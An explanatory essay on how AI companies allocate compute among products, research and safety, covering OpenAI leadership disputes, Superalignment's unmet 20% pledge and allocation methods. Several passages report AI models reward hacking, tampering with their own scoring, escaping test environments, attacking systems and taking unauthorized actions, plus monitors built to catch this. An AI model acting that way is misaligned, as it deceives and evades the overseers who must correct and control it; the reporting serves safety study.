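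Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in all, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). He later sued Altman, Brockman and the company, alleging that they "stole a charity". He asked the court to remove both men from their posts and undo the corporate restructuring, so a victory could have changed who decides OpenAI's compute budget. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself and had registered one through his family office.

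In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge adopted its finding the same day. The jury so never decided whether Altman and Brockman had breached a duty to the charity, as Tom's Hardware explains in *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk announced an appeal, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

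The evidence here is much better than in the Friar case, because the participants wrote the emails during the argument, before they knew who would win, and several of them later testified under oath. Each side still chose which messages to emphasise. The emails firmly establish that Musk sought control and that the others feared giving it to him, but they are weaker evidence of motive, since someone who wants power for himself can sincerely object to another person having it.

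### GPT-3 and the founders of Anthropic

OpenAI had to decide how to divide the machines that Microsoft's money paid for. Dario Amodei, then its vice-president of research, wanted to concentrate computing power on GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times as large as its predecessor. Journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history based on interviews with dozens of current and former employees, describes resentment among other researchers at the share that went to his project.

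Amodei's group had an unusually strong technical argument for large training runs. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, several of whom later co-founded Anthropic, had found that language models improved predictably as developers added compute, data and parameters, which made a large run a safer investment than it looked. Members of the group also believed that safety researchers needed to work on the most capable models. These predictable gains did little to reassure teams that had lost machines and thought robotics or another approach mattered more.

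GPT-3's final run took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Microsoft had built OpenAI a system with 10,000 graphics processors. If these were the type used for GPT-3 and averaged a fifth of their rated speed, the run would have occupied the whole system for roughly two weeks. According to its paper, OpenAI trained on part of a Microsoft cluster, so the run probably took longer but left some machines free. Trial runs also needed capacity. A two-week delay would hardly have divided a laboratory, so the conflict Hao describes must have been over giving one project priority for months.

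Amodei won the argument about compute, and GPT-3 was a success. According to Hao, Amodei's group then clashed with other leaders over how quickly to offer the model to customers and whether the group could trust Altman. Amodei and several colleagues left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. He has since denied that they left because of the Microsoft deal, saying they wanted to pursue their own view of how to develop AI carefully. Both accounts date from years later, and Amodei's is also a competitor's account of its own founding. In both, the compute dispute alone did not cause the split.

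### Altman's chip venture and his private investments

In the autumn of 2023, Altman was trying to raise tens of billions of dollars, partly from Middle Eastern investors, for a new company that would make AI chips and compete with Nvidia. Bloomberg reported this days after OpenAI's board dismissed him that November. More chips would have helped OpenAI, which was short of them, but the new company could have had different owners and no duty to OpenAI's charitable mission. Altman would also have been negotiating on both sides of any sale between the two companies.

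Bloomberg's sources said that Sutskever and his allies on the board objected to Altman using OpenAI's name to raise money for businesses that might not share its governance. This suggests that at least some directors knew of the plans, but it doesn't show how much Altman had told them or when. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in 2024 that he had not told the board about the launch of ChatGPT in advance, or that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund.

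The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The chip venture may have added to the distrust, but there is no good evidence that it was the main cause.

Altman had other conflicts of interest. WIRED reported in 2023 that OpenAI had signed a letter of intent in 2019 to buy $51 million of chips from Rain AI, a start-up in which he had personally invested more than $1 million. He was also an early investor in Cerebras, which agreed to its $10 billion deal with OpenAI in January 2026. In 2025 he stepped down as chair of the nuclear company Oklo, which wanted to be free to sell power to AI companies, including OpenAI.

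Altman held no direct equity in OpenAI when it reorganised in 2025, which makes these outside stakes matter more. If OpenAI overpays a supplier that he partly owns, he can gain while OpenAI's shareholders lose. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that Altman had been open about his investments and had followed company policy, but outsiders have largely had to take Taylor's word for it. *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) argues that the confidential listing papers OpenAI filed in June 2026 should lead to closer scrutiny of such dealings, because a public company has to disclose significant transactions with its executives' other businesses.

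### Tesla's Nvidia chips

Musk's conflict was more direct, since he ran both the company that gave up chips and the one that received them. In June 2024, CNBC reported on internal Nvidia emails. According to a December 2023 memo, Musk had redirected 12,000 H100s intended for Tesla to X, his social network, which worked closely with xAI. In exchange, Tesla would get chips that X had on order for later in 2024. CNBC calculated that the swap delayed more than $500 million worth of Tesla's processors by months.

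Musk confirmed the main point and wrote that Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on, so they would have sat in a warehouse until it finished an extension to its Texas factory. If so, the swap may have done Tesla very little harm, and letting scarce chips lie idle would have been wasteful. But Tesla could also have asked for something in return for its earlier place in the queue. Musk did not have to bargain over that, although an independent buyer and seller would have.

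Musk also had a financial reason to favour xAI, since he owned about 13% of Tesla's shares and a much larger share of xAI. Earlier that year he had said that he would rather build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes. Tesla shareholders sued him in Delaware within days of CNBC's report, alleging that he had diverted chips and staff to a competing company.

Tesla's board could have required directors without ties to xAI to approve such swaps. Instead, the board has drawn the companies closer, and in January 2026 Tesla disclosed that it would invest $2 billion in xAI. The evidence that chips were diverted is strong, because documents and Musk's statement agree. How much this hurt Tesla depends on when it could have used the chips, and the main evidence on that is Musk's account.

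### Microsoft's refusal to build everything

OpenAI and Microsoft disagreed about who should bear the risk of idle data centres. OpenAI wanted capacity faster than Microsoft would build it, and until 2025 it needed Microsoft's permission to use other providers. In June 2024, Microsoft allowed it to use data centres run by Oracle. That October, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had complained of too little computing power, and that some thought Microsoft would be to blame if a rival reached human-level AI first.

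Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he did not want too much of Microsoft's business to depend on hosting one customer. He also did not want to fill its data centres with one generation of chips just before a better one arrived. This position was reasonable for a supplier with many other customers, but much less reasonable when combined with an exclusive contract, because OpenAI could not then find another supplier to take the risk.

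The companies settled the matter in 2025 with an agreement in which Microsoft gave up its hold on OpenAI's orders and OpenAI made a large new commitment to buy Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft was short of computing capacity that autumn, which suggests it had been too cautious. But if OpenAI cannot pay for all the capacity it has since ordered, Oracle and its other suppliers will bear losses that Microsoft chose not to risk.

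### Researchers and product executives at Meta

Teams at Meta have also quarrelled over compute, even though the company has plenty of cash. The Information reported in 2023 that researchers behind Meta's first LLaMA language model had left after a struggle for computing resources with a team working on another model. Only a manager above both teams had a clear interest in settling the dispute for the company as a whole.

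Meta's executives later disagreed about what the company's AI should be for. Mark Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang in 2025 to run a new laboratory. That December, The New York Times reported that Chris Cox, the product chief, and Andrew Bosworth, the technology chief, wanted Wang's team to use Instagram and Facebook data to train a model that would improve Meta's feeds and advertising, while Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first. The newspaper also reported that Meta had asked Bosworth to take $2 billion from his virtual-reality division's proposed budget for Wang's team.

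These accounts come from unnamed employees, and retelling can make a disagreement in one meeting sound like a feud. If they are accurate, the product executives had the better case on near-term revenue and Wang had the better case on long-term capability. Zuckerberg had the final say because he held a majority of the votes.

### Money, control and safety

| Dispute | Mainly about | Who could decide | Result | Best evidence |
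|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friar and Altman, 2026 | Money | Altman and the board | Buying continued and the listing moved to 2027 | Unnamed sources, partly confirmed on record |
| Musk and his co-founders, 2017–2018 | Control | The founders jointly | Musk left | Emails and sworn testimony |
| GPT-3, 2019–2020 | Research priorities, then safety and trust | OpenAI's executives | Amodei's group got the compute, then left | Later interviews |
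| Altman's chip venture, 2023 | Control and conflict of interest | OpenAI's board, for its own dealings with the venture | The board dismissed Altman, mainly for other reasons, and he returned | Unnamed sources |
| Tesla's chips, 2023–2024 | Conflict of interest | Musk | X received the chips first | Nvidia emails and Musk's confirmation |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, 2024–2025 | Money | Microsoft, under its contract | OpenAI became free to buy elsewhere | Nadella's interview and the revised contracts |
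| Meta's AI teams, 2023–2025 | Research priorities | Zuckerberg | Researchers left after the first quarrel; no public outcome for the second | Unnamed sources |

The disputes about money were the easiest to settle. Microsoft and OpenAI could find another supplier to take the risk, and Altman and Friar could postpone a listing. Control is harder to divide because only one person can have final authority, and Musk left when he could not have it. These cases are not a fair sample, because a dispute resolved privately, such as when a finance chief talks her chief executive out of a bad contract, leads to no lawsuit and probably no leak.

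Safety was openly part of the dispute only in the case of GPT-3, and even then the safety-minded group wanted more compute for its model. The 2017 emails cite the danger of one person controlling a very powerful AI as a reason to refuse Musk's terms, not as a reason to buy less compute. None of the reporting on Friar suggests that she or OpenAI's directors objected to a contract because of what the extra capacity might be used to train.

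## How capacity is divided between products, research and experiments

Most decisions about who gets which machines are routine and never become public disputes. For example, OpenAI has to reassign a project's chips when the project ends, and a company whose product sells faster than expected has to decide which team will give up machines to serve it. OpenAI and Microsoft have described in some detail how they make these choices. Google and Meta have given less detail, and Anthropic has published only the resulting cost.

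### OpenAI's three levels of decision

Brockman explained OpenAI's process in a 2025 podcast interview with Matthew Berman. Top executives, at the time Altman and Fidji Simo, set the split between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divide the research share among projects. A small team handles daily changes. When a new project needs chips, the team looks for projects that are winding down and reassigns theirs.

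Some of these people have since left their posts. Simo left in July 2026, and Brockman took over the products she ran. Sachin Katti, the head of infrastructure and compute, left that post in November. His successor, Uday Ruddarraju, reports to Brockman, according to India TV's *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15*. NDTV's *Who Is Indian-American Uday Ruddarraju?*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Ruddarraju came from xAI in 2025 and had been chief technology officer for compute since July. Jakub Pachocki still signed *An Alien Mind* (2026) as chief scientist in September. Mark Chen was chief research officer in February, and no one has reported a change.

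Altman remains chief executive, but Brockman runs daily operations, according to a report in The Verge summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Brockman could therefore settle a dispute over compute between ChatGPT and a research project before it reaches Altman. That should make decisions faster, but research then has to rely on Pachocki and Chen to object when products take too much compute.

OpenAI researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report based on accounts from ten current and former employees. People close to the company said executives had often refused requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or had granted them too little to test their ideas properly. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, wanted more computing power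 and staff for models that keep learning after training. Pachocki thought the company's existing approach was more promising, and Tworek left in January 2026.

Chen disputed the report's portrayal of OpenAI as turning away from research. He said that most of its compute still went to long-term, foundational research, spread over hundreds of projects. Both accounts could be true if Chen counts work on the next generation of language models as foundational research. Foundational research could then take most of the compute while a researcher with a different idea gets almost none.

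### The image launch and the end of Sora

In March 2025 OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT, and people used it far more than the company had planned. About 130 million users made more than 700 million images in the first week. Altman wrote that the company's graphics processors were "melting" and introduced temporary limits on use. OpenAI also took chips from research to serve the new users. Brockman later called this "sacrificing the future for the present" in a company video, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*.

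OpenAI has never said how many chips it moved, for how long, or which research slowed down. Brockman described the move in December 2025 while arguing that the company needed more data centres, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice. Gizmodo suspected that he was also making excuses for falling behind Google. But the basic claim that OpenAI took chips from research is credible, because the company needed machines within days and could not wait for new capacity.

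The decision to cancel the Sora video generator was slower and more deliberate. By April 2026 OpenAI had dropped it and other "side quests" to concentrate on products such as coding tools for businesses, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*. Brockman told Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the company's top two applications were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and it did not have enough compute even for those.

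Keeping Sora would also have meant funding two lines of research, because OpenAI had built it differently from its GPT models and improvements to one did little for the other. OpenAI kept its image generator, which is based on the GPT architecture. Brockman told Kantrowitz that research on the Sora models would continue for use in robotics. OpenAI therefore gave up the product but kept some of the research, the reverse of what it did in March 2025.

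Before OpenAI cancelled Sora, people who worked on it had complained of a shortage of computing capacity. They felt neglected because executives considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT, The Irish Times reports. A product that gets little capacity will probably improve slowly and attract fewer users, and executives may then take its weak results as a reason to cut its capacity further.

### Where the money went

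The best public estimate of how OpenAI divides its compute is still Epoch AI's for 2024, in which research and development took $5 billion of the $6.8 billion spent, or 74%. The $5 billion includes $2 billion for research compute that depends on an assumption. Press reports gave only $1 billion, because OpenAI was spreading the cost over "multiple years" in its accounts, and Epoch AI doubled that figure by assuming a two-year spread.

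If OpenAI spread the cost over three years instead, research and development would come to $6 billion, or 77% of the total. The conclusion that most of the compute went to research and development does not depend much on this assumption. The inference figure also probably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

To find out how much of the $5 billion paid for finished models, Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. This window allows for the delay between training a model and releasing it. For every model except GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP used in training and converted them to dollars. The ranges are wide. Sora Turbo, for example, may have taken from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

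The finding that final runs took a minority of the money holds despite this uncertainty. With every input at the top of its range and chips at 40% of their rated speed, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion and the other models about $0.5 billion combined, for a total of a third of the $5 billion. With middle values, all the final runs would have cost around $460 million, or 9%.

Besides small experiments, the remaining money paid for trial versions of large models, failed runs, and work on models released after the window closed. Still, a company that budgets only for its final runs would leave out most of what it takes to produce a model.

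The breakdown of Anthropic's spending is newer, and the estimates by Tom's Hardware show how it changed in a year.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

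On these estimates, about 70% of the increase in spending went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic did not have enough machines for its customers at the time. Moving a tenth of its training, research and internal compute to them would have increased the compute serving them by about a quarter.

The way Anthropic divided its machines contributed to the shortage its customers faced. The division was not necessarily a mistake, because serving costs fell from 88% of revenue to 15% in a year, and some of that improvement must have come from research on better and more efficient models. Internal use also covers employees in every department who work with Claude, so the research share is smaller than the figure in the last row.

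### Microsoft, Google and Meta

Microsoft has to divide its chips among cloud customers, its own products and its researchers. Amy Hood, the finance chief, told investors in January 2026 that the company had first met the needs of its own products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then those of its research and development teams, and had given the rest to customers of Azure, its cloud business. Azure's revenue had grown 39% in the latest quarter. Hood said the figure would have been above 40% if Azure had received all the graphics processors that came into service in the previous two quarters.

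Satya Nadella defended the order on the same call, saying Microsoft wanted to build the most valuable set of customers over their lifetime rather than maximise one business while supply was short. The argument is reasonable, because a company that subscribes to Copilot may stay for years and buy other software. But investors can see Azure's growth every quarter and cannot easily check a forecast of lifetime value. Microsoft's shares fell about 10% the next day, although investors were also worried about its spending and its dependence on OpenAI.

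At Google, Thomas Kurian runs the cloud business and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, the main AI laboratory. Both report to Sundar Pichai, who also has to supply Search, YouTube and the Gemini app. In April 2026, Pichai said he expected just over half of Google's investment in machine-learning compute that year to go to the cloud business. Some of that serves Anthropic, so Google is selling a competitor the use of chips that its own researchers could use. The revenue helps pay for the next data centre, and Google's stake in Anthropic gains value if Anthropic does well.

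Google's own products have also been short of compute. Pichai told employees in November 2025 that the Gemini app would probably have gained more users if Google had been able to offer its Veo video generator to more people, according to CNBC, which heard a recording of the meeting. Google has not disclosed how much compute DeepMind gets.

Meta divides its computing capacity mainly between the ranking systems that select posts and advertisements and the large models that Alexandr Wang's lab trains. Susan Li, the finance chief, told investors in 2024 that Meta was building infrastructure it could switch between the two as their value changed. Ranking systems have an advantage in this comparison because Meta can test a better one on some users and measure the added revenue within weeks, whereas Li expected new generative products to take much longer to pay off.

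Meta has continued to give ranking new machines since Wang arrived. Li said in January 2026 that in the previous quarter the company had doubled the number of graphics processors training its main advertising model. She also said demand for compute inside the company had grown even faster than supply.

### Ranking, quotas and internal prices

The simplest way to divide scarce chips is for executives to rank the uses and supply them from the top down. Hood described such a ranking at Microsoft, and Brockman described one for OpenAI's products. Ranking works quickly in an emergency and can concentrate enough machines on one very large project. But it depends on a few people's judgement, and if they wrongly rank an idea near the bottom, nobody else has the machines to show that it works. One former OpenAI employee told The Irish Times that people outside the favoured projects felt like second-class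 citizens.

A team quota gives each group a fixed amount of compute for a period and lets it choose its own experiments. OpenAI set compute budgets at quarterly meetings in 2023 and 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Researchers whose projects came up between meetings could ask for extra capacity, called "flex" compute. Quotas let a team plan a three-month project without defending it every week. They also encourage a team to run weak experiments, since it may fear that returning unused machines will shrink its next quota.

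Flex requests are supposed to correct for this, but they return the decision to executives. Fortune's sources said that Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, told teams when the company had refused a request, and that the technology chief, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. They also said that the company routinely turned down a safety team's requests.

The third method is to charge teams an internal price for chips. Each team gets a budget of credits to spend, and the price rises until requests match the supply. If a team would rather keep its credits than spend them on 500 chips, it leaves the chips for other teams, so managers don't have to judge every experiment. OpenAI's "credits" do not seem to work like this, because executives grant them project by project.

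Google Brain, the laboratory that later merged with DeepMind, used something close to a market to allocate chips. David Luan, who worked at both OpenAI and Google, described it in a 2024 interview with the podcast Latent Space. Each researcher had a credit that bought a number of chips depending on supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade about 20 colleagues to give up their work. Luan thought this was one reason OpenAI beat Google to large language models, because OpenAI could put most of its machines behind one project. Noam Shazeer, a leading Google researcher, compared the old system to a universal basic income in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, and said Google had run Gemini mostly from the top down.

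Luan's account is a good argument against giving everyone an equal budget, but a weaker one against allocating compute by price. Google could have given one team a much larger budget and still let the others trade. Someone would have had to decide which team deserved it, which is the same judgement a ranking requires. Pricing compute in dollars raises a similar problem, because product teams can pay from this quarter's sales and researchers cannot. Unless executives set aside a budget for research, product teams will outbid researchers whenever demand is high.

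A company can use all three methods together. Executives could rank products against research, as they do at OpenAI, give research teams quotas, and let teams trade capacity they don't need. Trading is probably most useful for small experiments, where a mistake wastes little compute and the researchers know more than their managers.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips on a research project that will produce a new model in 90 days. Customers are waiting, so an executive proposes moving 1,000 of the chips to serve them for the quarter. At $2 per chip-hour, with each dollar of inference supporting three dollars of revenue as in Amodei's example, the company gains:

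1,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days × $2 × 3 ≈ $13 million

The company pays for the chips either way, so it keeps almost all of this.

The project needs 900,000 chip-days. With 9,000 chips, it completes 810,000 of them in the quarter. When the other 1,000 chips return, the remaining 90,000 take another nine days, so the new model is nine days late.

Suppose the model would add $2 million a day in income, after running costs, for one year. The table shows three ways to value the delay, using an interest rate of 15% a year.

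| What the delay does | Cost of the delay | Result of moving the chips |
|---|---|---|
| The model still sells for a full year, starting nine days later | About $3 million in interest | Gain of about $10 million |
| A newer model replaces it on the original date, so it loses nine days of sales | $18 million | Loss of about $5 million |
| It also loses 5% of its remaining income because customers have signed with a rival | About $54 million | Loss of about $41 million |

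The chips, revenue and length of the delay are the same in all three rows. In the second row, moving the chips is profitable if the new model adds less than $1.44 million a day ($13 million ÷ 9 days). An executive who expects rivals to keep releasing models on schedule should protect research much more than one who thinks customers will wait.

The size of the project matters too. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI trained Astra, its newest model as of September 2026, on more than 100,000 graphics processors. Taking 1,000 chips from a 100,000-chip project for 90 days delays it by less than a day, if the work can be spread evenly over the remaining machines. The move would then be a mistake only if the new model added more than $14 million a day.

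The delay is also harder to predict than in the example. The 1,000 chips may be running an experiment whose results nobody needs until next year, so moving them would delay nothing important. Or the experiment may determine the design of the whole run, and the other chips may have to wait for it. The head of research usually knows which is true but also wants to keep the chips. The product team's $13 million appears in the accounts at the end of the quarter, so an executive choosing between the two teams will find it easier to defend taking chips from research.

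## How much compute safety work receives

Safety researchers compete for chips with product teams and other researchers, and few figures for their share have been published. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it then had to one safety problem, but the team leading the work reportedly never got close to that much. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which presents an economic model of how a company should divide its compute.

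### Experiments, tests and monitoring

Alignment research tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, and much of it involves training models and studying how they behave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one such experiment. Researchers collected 80 training environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) in which models had cheated or could cheat, and trained a large Claude model on them. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and was willing to tamper with its own scoring. Several of Anthropic's released models behaved much better in the same cybersecurity simulations. The experiment required training and repeatedly running a large model that the company would never sell.

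Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, usually before release. Testers may run a single cybersecurity evaluation thousands of times.

Monitoring uses other AI systems to check a model's actions while it works, so it needs more compute as the model is used more. Suppose a monitor needs a twentieth of the compute of the model it watches, and half of a company's compute goes to inference. Monitoring all of that inference would take 2.5% of the company's total. The compute used for safety would then grow with sales even if researchers started no new safety projects.

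People disagree about how much of this work counts as safety. In 2023 OpenAI described reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, as one of its alignment techniques, but it also helped turn a language model into ChatGPT. Similarly, when developers fix a training environment that rewards cheating, the model picks up fewer bad habits and learns more of the intended skill. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards. The company could count the lost compute as safety work or as ordinary model development.

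In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals, the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work. It doubts that a regulator could separate the two, since the company knows far more about each project.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute. Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI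 Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Ten months later, both leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to about six people familiar with the team's work, it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI's promise covered four years, but the team's compute came from the regular quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its "flex" requests. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

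When Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he gave a shortage of compute as one of several reasons. He wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", he wrote, and found it increasingly hard to do its research. He joined Anthropic later that month.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, which Sutskever had voted for. Sutskever never came back to work, and nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its share. Another source said the team had lacked compute from the beginning, which would mean the fight over Altman's dismissal was not the only cause.

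The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, but Leike complained of the shortage under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and described an approach with more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical work about future ones. Kahn gives no figure for the compute the team received.

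### What the 20% could have meant

According to one source, OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and then most of the compute in the fourth.

The base year matters as much as the schedule. The words "secured to date" appear to fix the promised amount at its July 2023 level, while OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year through 2025. The table shows the promised compute as a share of each year's total if capacity keeps tripling.

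| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the first year's compute, spread over four years | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 20% of the first year's compute, supplied afresh each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 20% of whatever compute OpenAI has each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If OpenAI has 1 unit of compute in the first year and triples it each year, it has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units over the four years. Superalignment would get 0.2 units on the narrowest reading, 0.8 on the middle one and 8 on the broadest, which is 40 times the narrowest. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to include future purchases. "Secured" might also cover machines that OpenAI had ordered by July 2023 but not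 yet received, which would make the promise larger than the amounts in the first two rows.

The narrow reading fits badly with the research plan, under which the team would need most of its compute after building an automated researcher. Even if OpenAI had saved the whole amount for the fourth year, it would have been only 0.7% of that year's compute.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise also depends on how the promise is read. If OpenAI owed the team 20% in the first year, the sources' accounts show that it broke the promise. But on the narrowest reading, it owed only about 4% of a year's compute by the time it disbanded the team, and the team could have received that much without coming close to 20%.

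OpenAI could also argue that it promised the compute to a research problem rather than to one team, since the announcement expected "many teams to contribute". But it could not fairly count safety work on ChatGPT, which the announcement described as additional. The team was gone with more than three years of the pledge left, and outsiders then had no single group whose share of compute they could ask about.

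### What companies have disclosed since

Anthropic's 6% is more recent, but it comes from employees' best-effort labels for a single week. Applied to the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware estimates for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, it would mean about $360 million for safety, or 4% of Anthropic's total compute spending. This estimate assumes the week was typical and counts all internal use as research. The 6% may also leave out the systems that check customers' requests, because those run as inference.

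The leaked breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending has no separate line for safety. Google does not disclose how much compute Google DeepMind gets, so even if the laboratory published the percentage it uses for safety, readers could not work out the amount.

OpenAI and Anthropic added monitoring after their models gained access to outside computer systems during tests. OpenAI's new tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pause the model automatically if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect, and extended its after-the-fact checks to most of its own use of AI agents. Anthropic gives no figure for the compute this takes.

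Anthropic has said more about staff. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers switched from training models to safeguards and security. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the engineers when reporting the response to the incidents, but the effort began in early April, before the incidents came to light in July. At the time, Anthropic was worried that attackers would target its new Mythos model and that its use of agents was growing faster than its defences.

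The moves were temporary. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Much of the work protected Anthropic's own systems, for instance by cutting the number of accounts with access to its models. The figure of 150 engineers is therefore a poor measure of how many people study whether models are safe. But a compute percentage would not show that the effort took priority over other work, including some research, or that product teams stopped developing most new features.

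### The call for one third

The best-known proposal for a much larger share is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024. Its 25 authors, who include several of the field's most prominent researchers, asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that this would be comparable to spending on capabilities, and contrasted it with an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. They gave no calculation to support the figure of a third.

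The proposal covers money, so a company could meet it partly by hiring people. If Anthropic applied it to compute alone, it would spend about $2 billion (a third of $5.93 billion) on compute for safety work in six months, more than five times the rough estimate above.

A company could also get much closer to a third by relabelling existing research as safety. Bengio and colleagues count work on robustness, bias and the testing of general capabilities as safety, and companies already do much of this work because customers want reliable products. A company that labels 6% of its research as safety could reach about a third by relabelling another 27%.

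Extra compute also does little good if a team lacks people to use it or ideas worth testing. Bengio and colleagues say that training bigger models will not solve these problems, and that some may need breakthroughs. Anthropic's own testing supports this. The company admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal how severe its models' misalignment was. It has since added tests such as a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, which checks whether the model will break the rules. Running the older tests more often would probably not have revealed what the new exercise was designed to find.

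AI agents may make the shortage of people less important. In one Anthropic project, nine Claude agents worked on a safety problem for 800 hours in total, using about $18,000 of compute. They closed 97% of the targeted performance gap, while two people working for a week closed 23%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At that price, $360 million would pay for 20,000 such projects. Someone would still have to choose that many useful problems and check the answers, and checking is easier when a problem has a clear score. In another study of automated alignment research, Anthropic cautions that the failures it studied were narrower than those in real products, and that it did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

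Gan's model shows how much depends on the value of extra compute. It assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns by studying the models it has released. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Starting from a share of 5%, the rate of learning is:

½ + ½ × √(new share ÷ 5%)

Doubling the share to 10% would produce 21% more learning. Raising it to a third of all compute, nearly seven times the original share, would produce 79% more. These returns are assumed rather than measured, and a team as short of compute as Leike's reportedly was might gain far more from its first extra chips.

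Gan's model also compares taking the extra machines from customers with taking them from capability research. Taking them from customers keeps the next AI model on schedule, while taking them from capability research delays it but gives safety researchers more time. In Gan's baseline, taking them from research is better once research uses more than 64% of a company's compute. Anthropic used at least 73% of its compute for something other than paying customers in the first half of 2026, so Gan concludes that the machines should come from its capability research. Excluding free users lowers that figure to about 66%, based on the Tom's Hardware estimate, and also excluding employees' everyday use of Claude could bring it below the 64% threshold.

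### What a verifiable commitment would specify

A company that wanted outsiders to be able to check its promise would have to settle the questions that OpenAI left open in 2023.

| Question | OpenAI's pledge | A version that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| A share of what? | Compute "secured to date" | All chip-hours used in the quarter, adjusted for the speed of the chips |
| When? | Over four years | A minimum for every quarter |
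| For what work? | Superintelligence alignment, by many teams | Named kinds of project, with monitoring reported separately |
| Who checks? | Not stated | An outside auditor with access to the records of each job |
| What if the company falls short? | Not stated | It publishes the shortfall and makes it up the next quarter |

Monitoring needs to be counted separately because a company could otherwise meet its target by serving more customers, which requires more monitoring. Adjusting for chip speed stops the company from meeting the target by giving safety teams its oldest chips. If those teams cannot use their full share, the company could offer the rest to outside researchers. This partly answers the objection that safety research is limited by people and ideas rather than compute.

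AI Futures Project proposes a way to discourage companies from relabelling capability research as safety research. The government would require companies to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum would start at around 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for capabilities, and could later rise to 25%.

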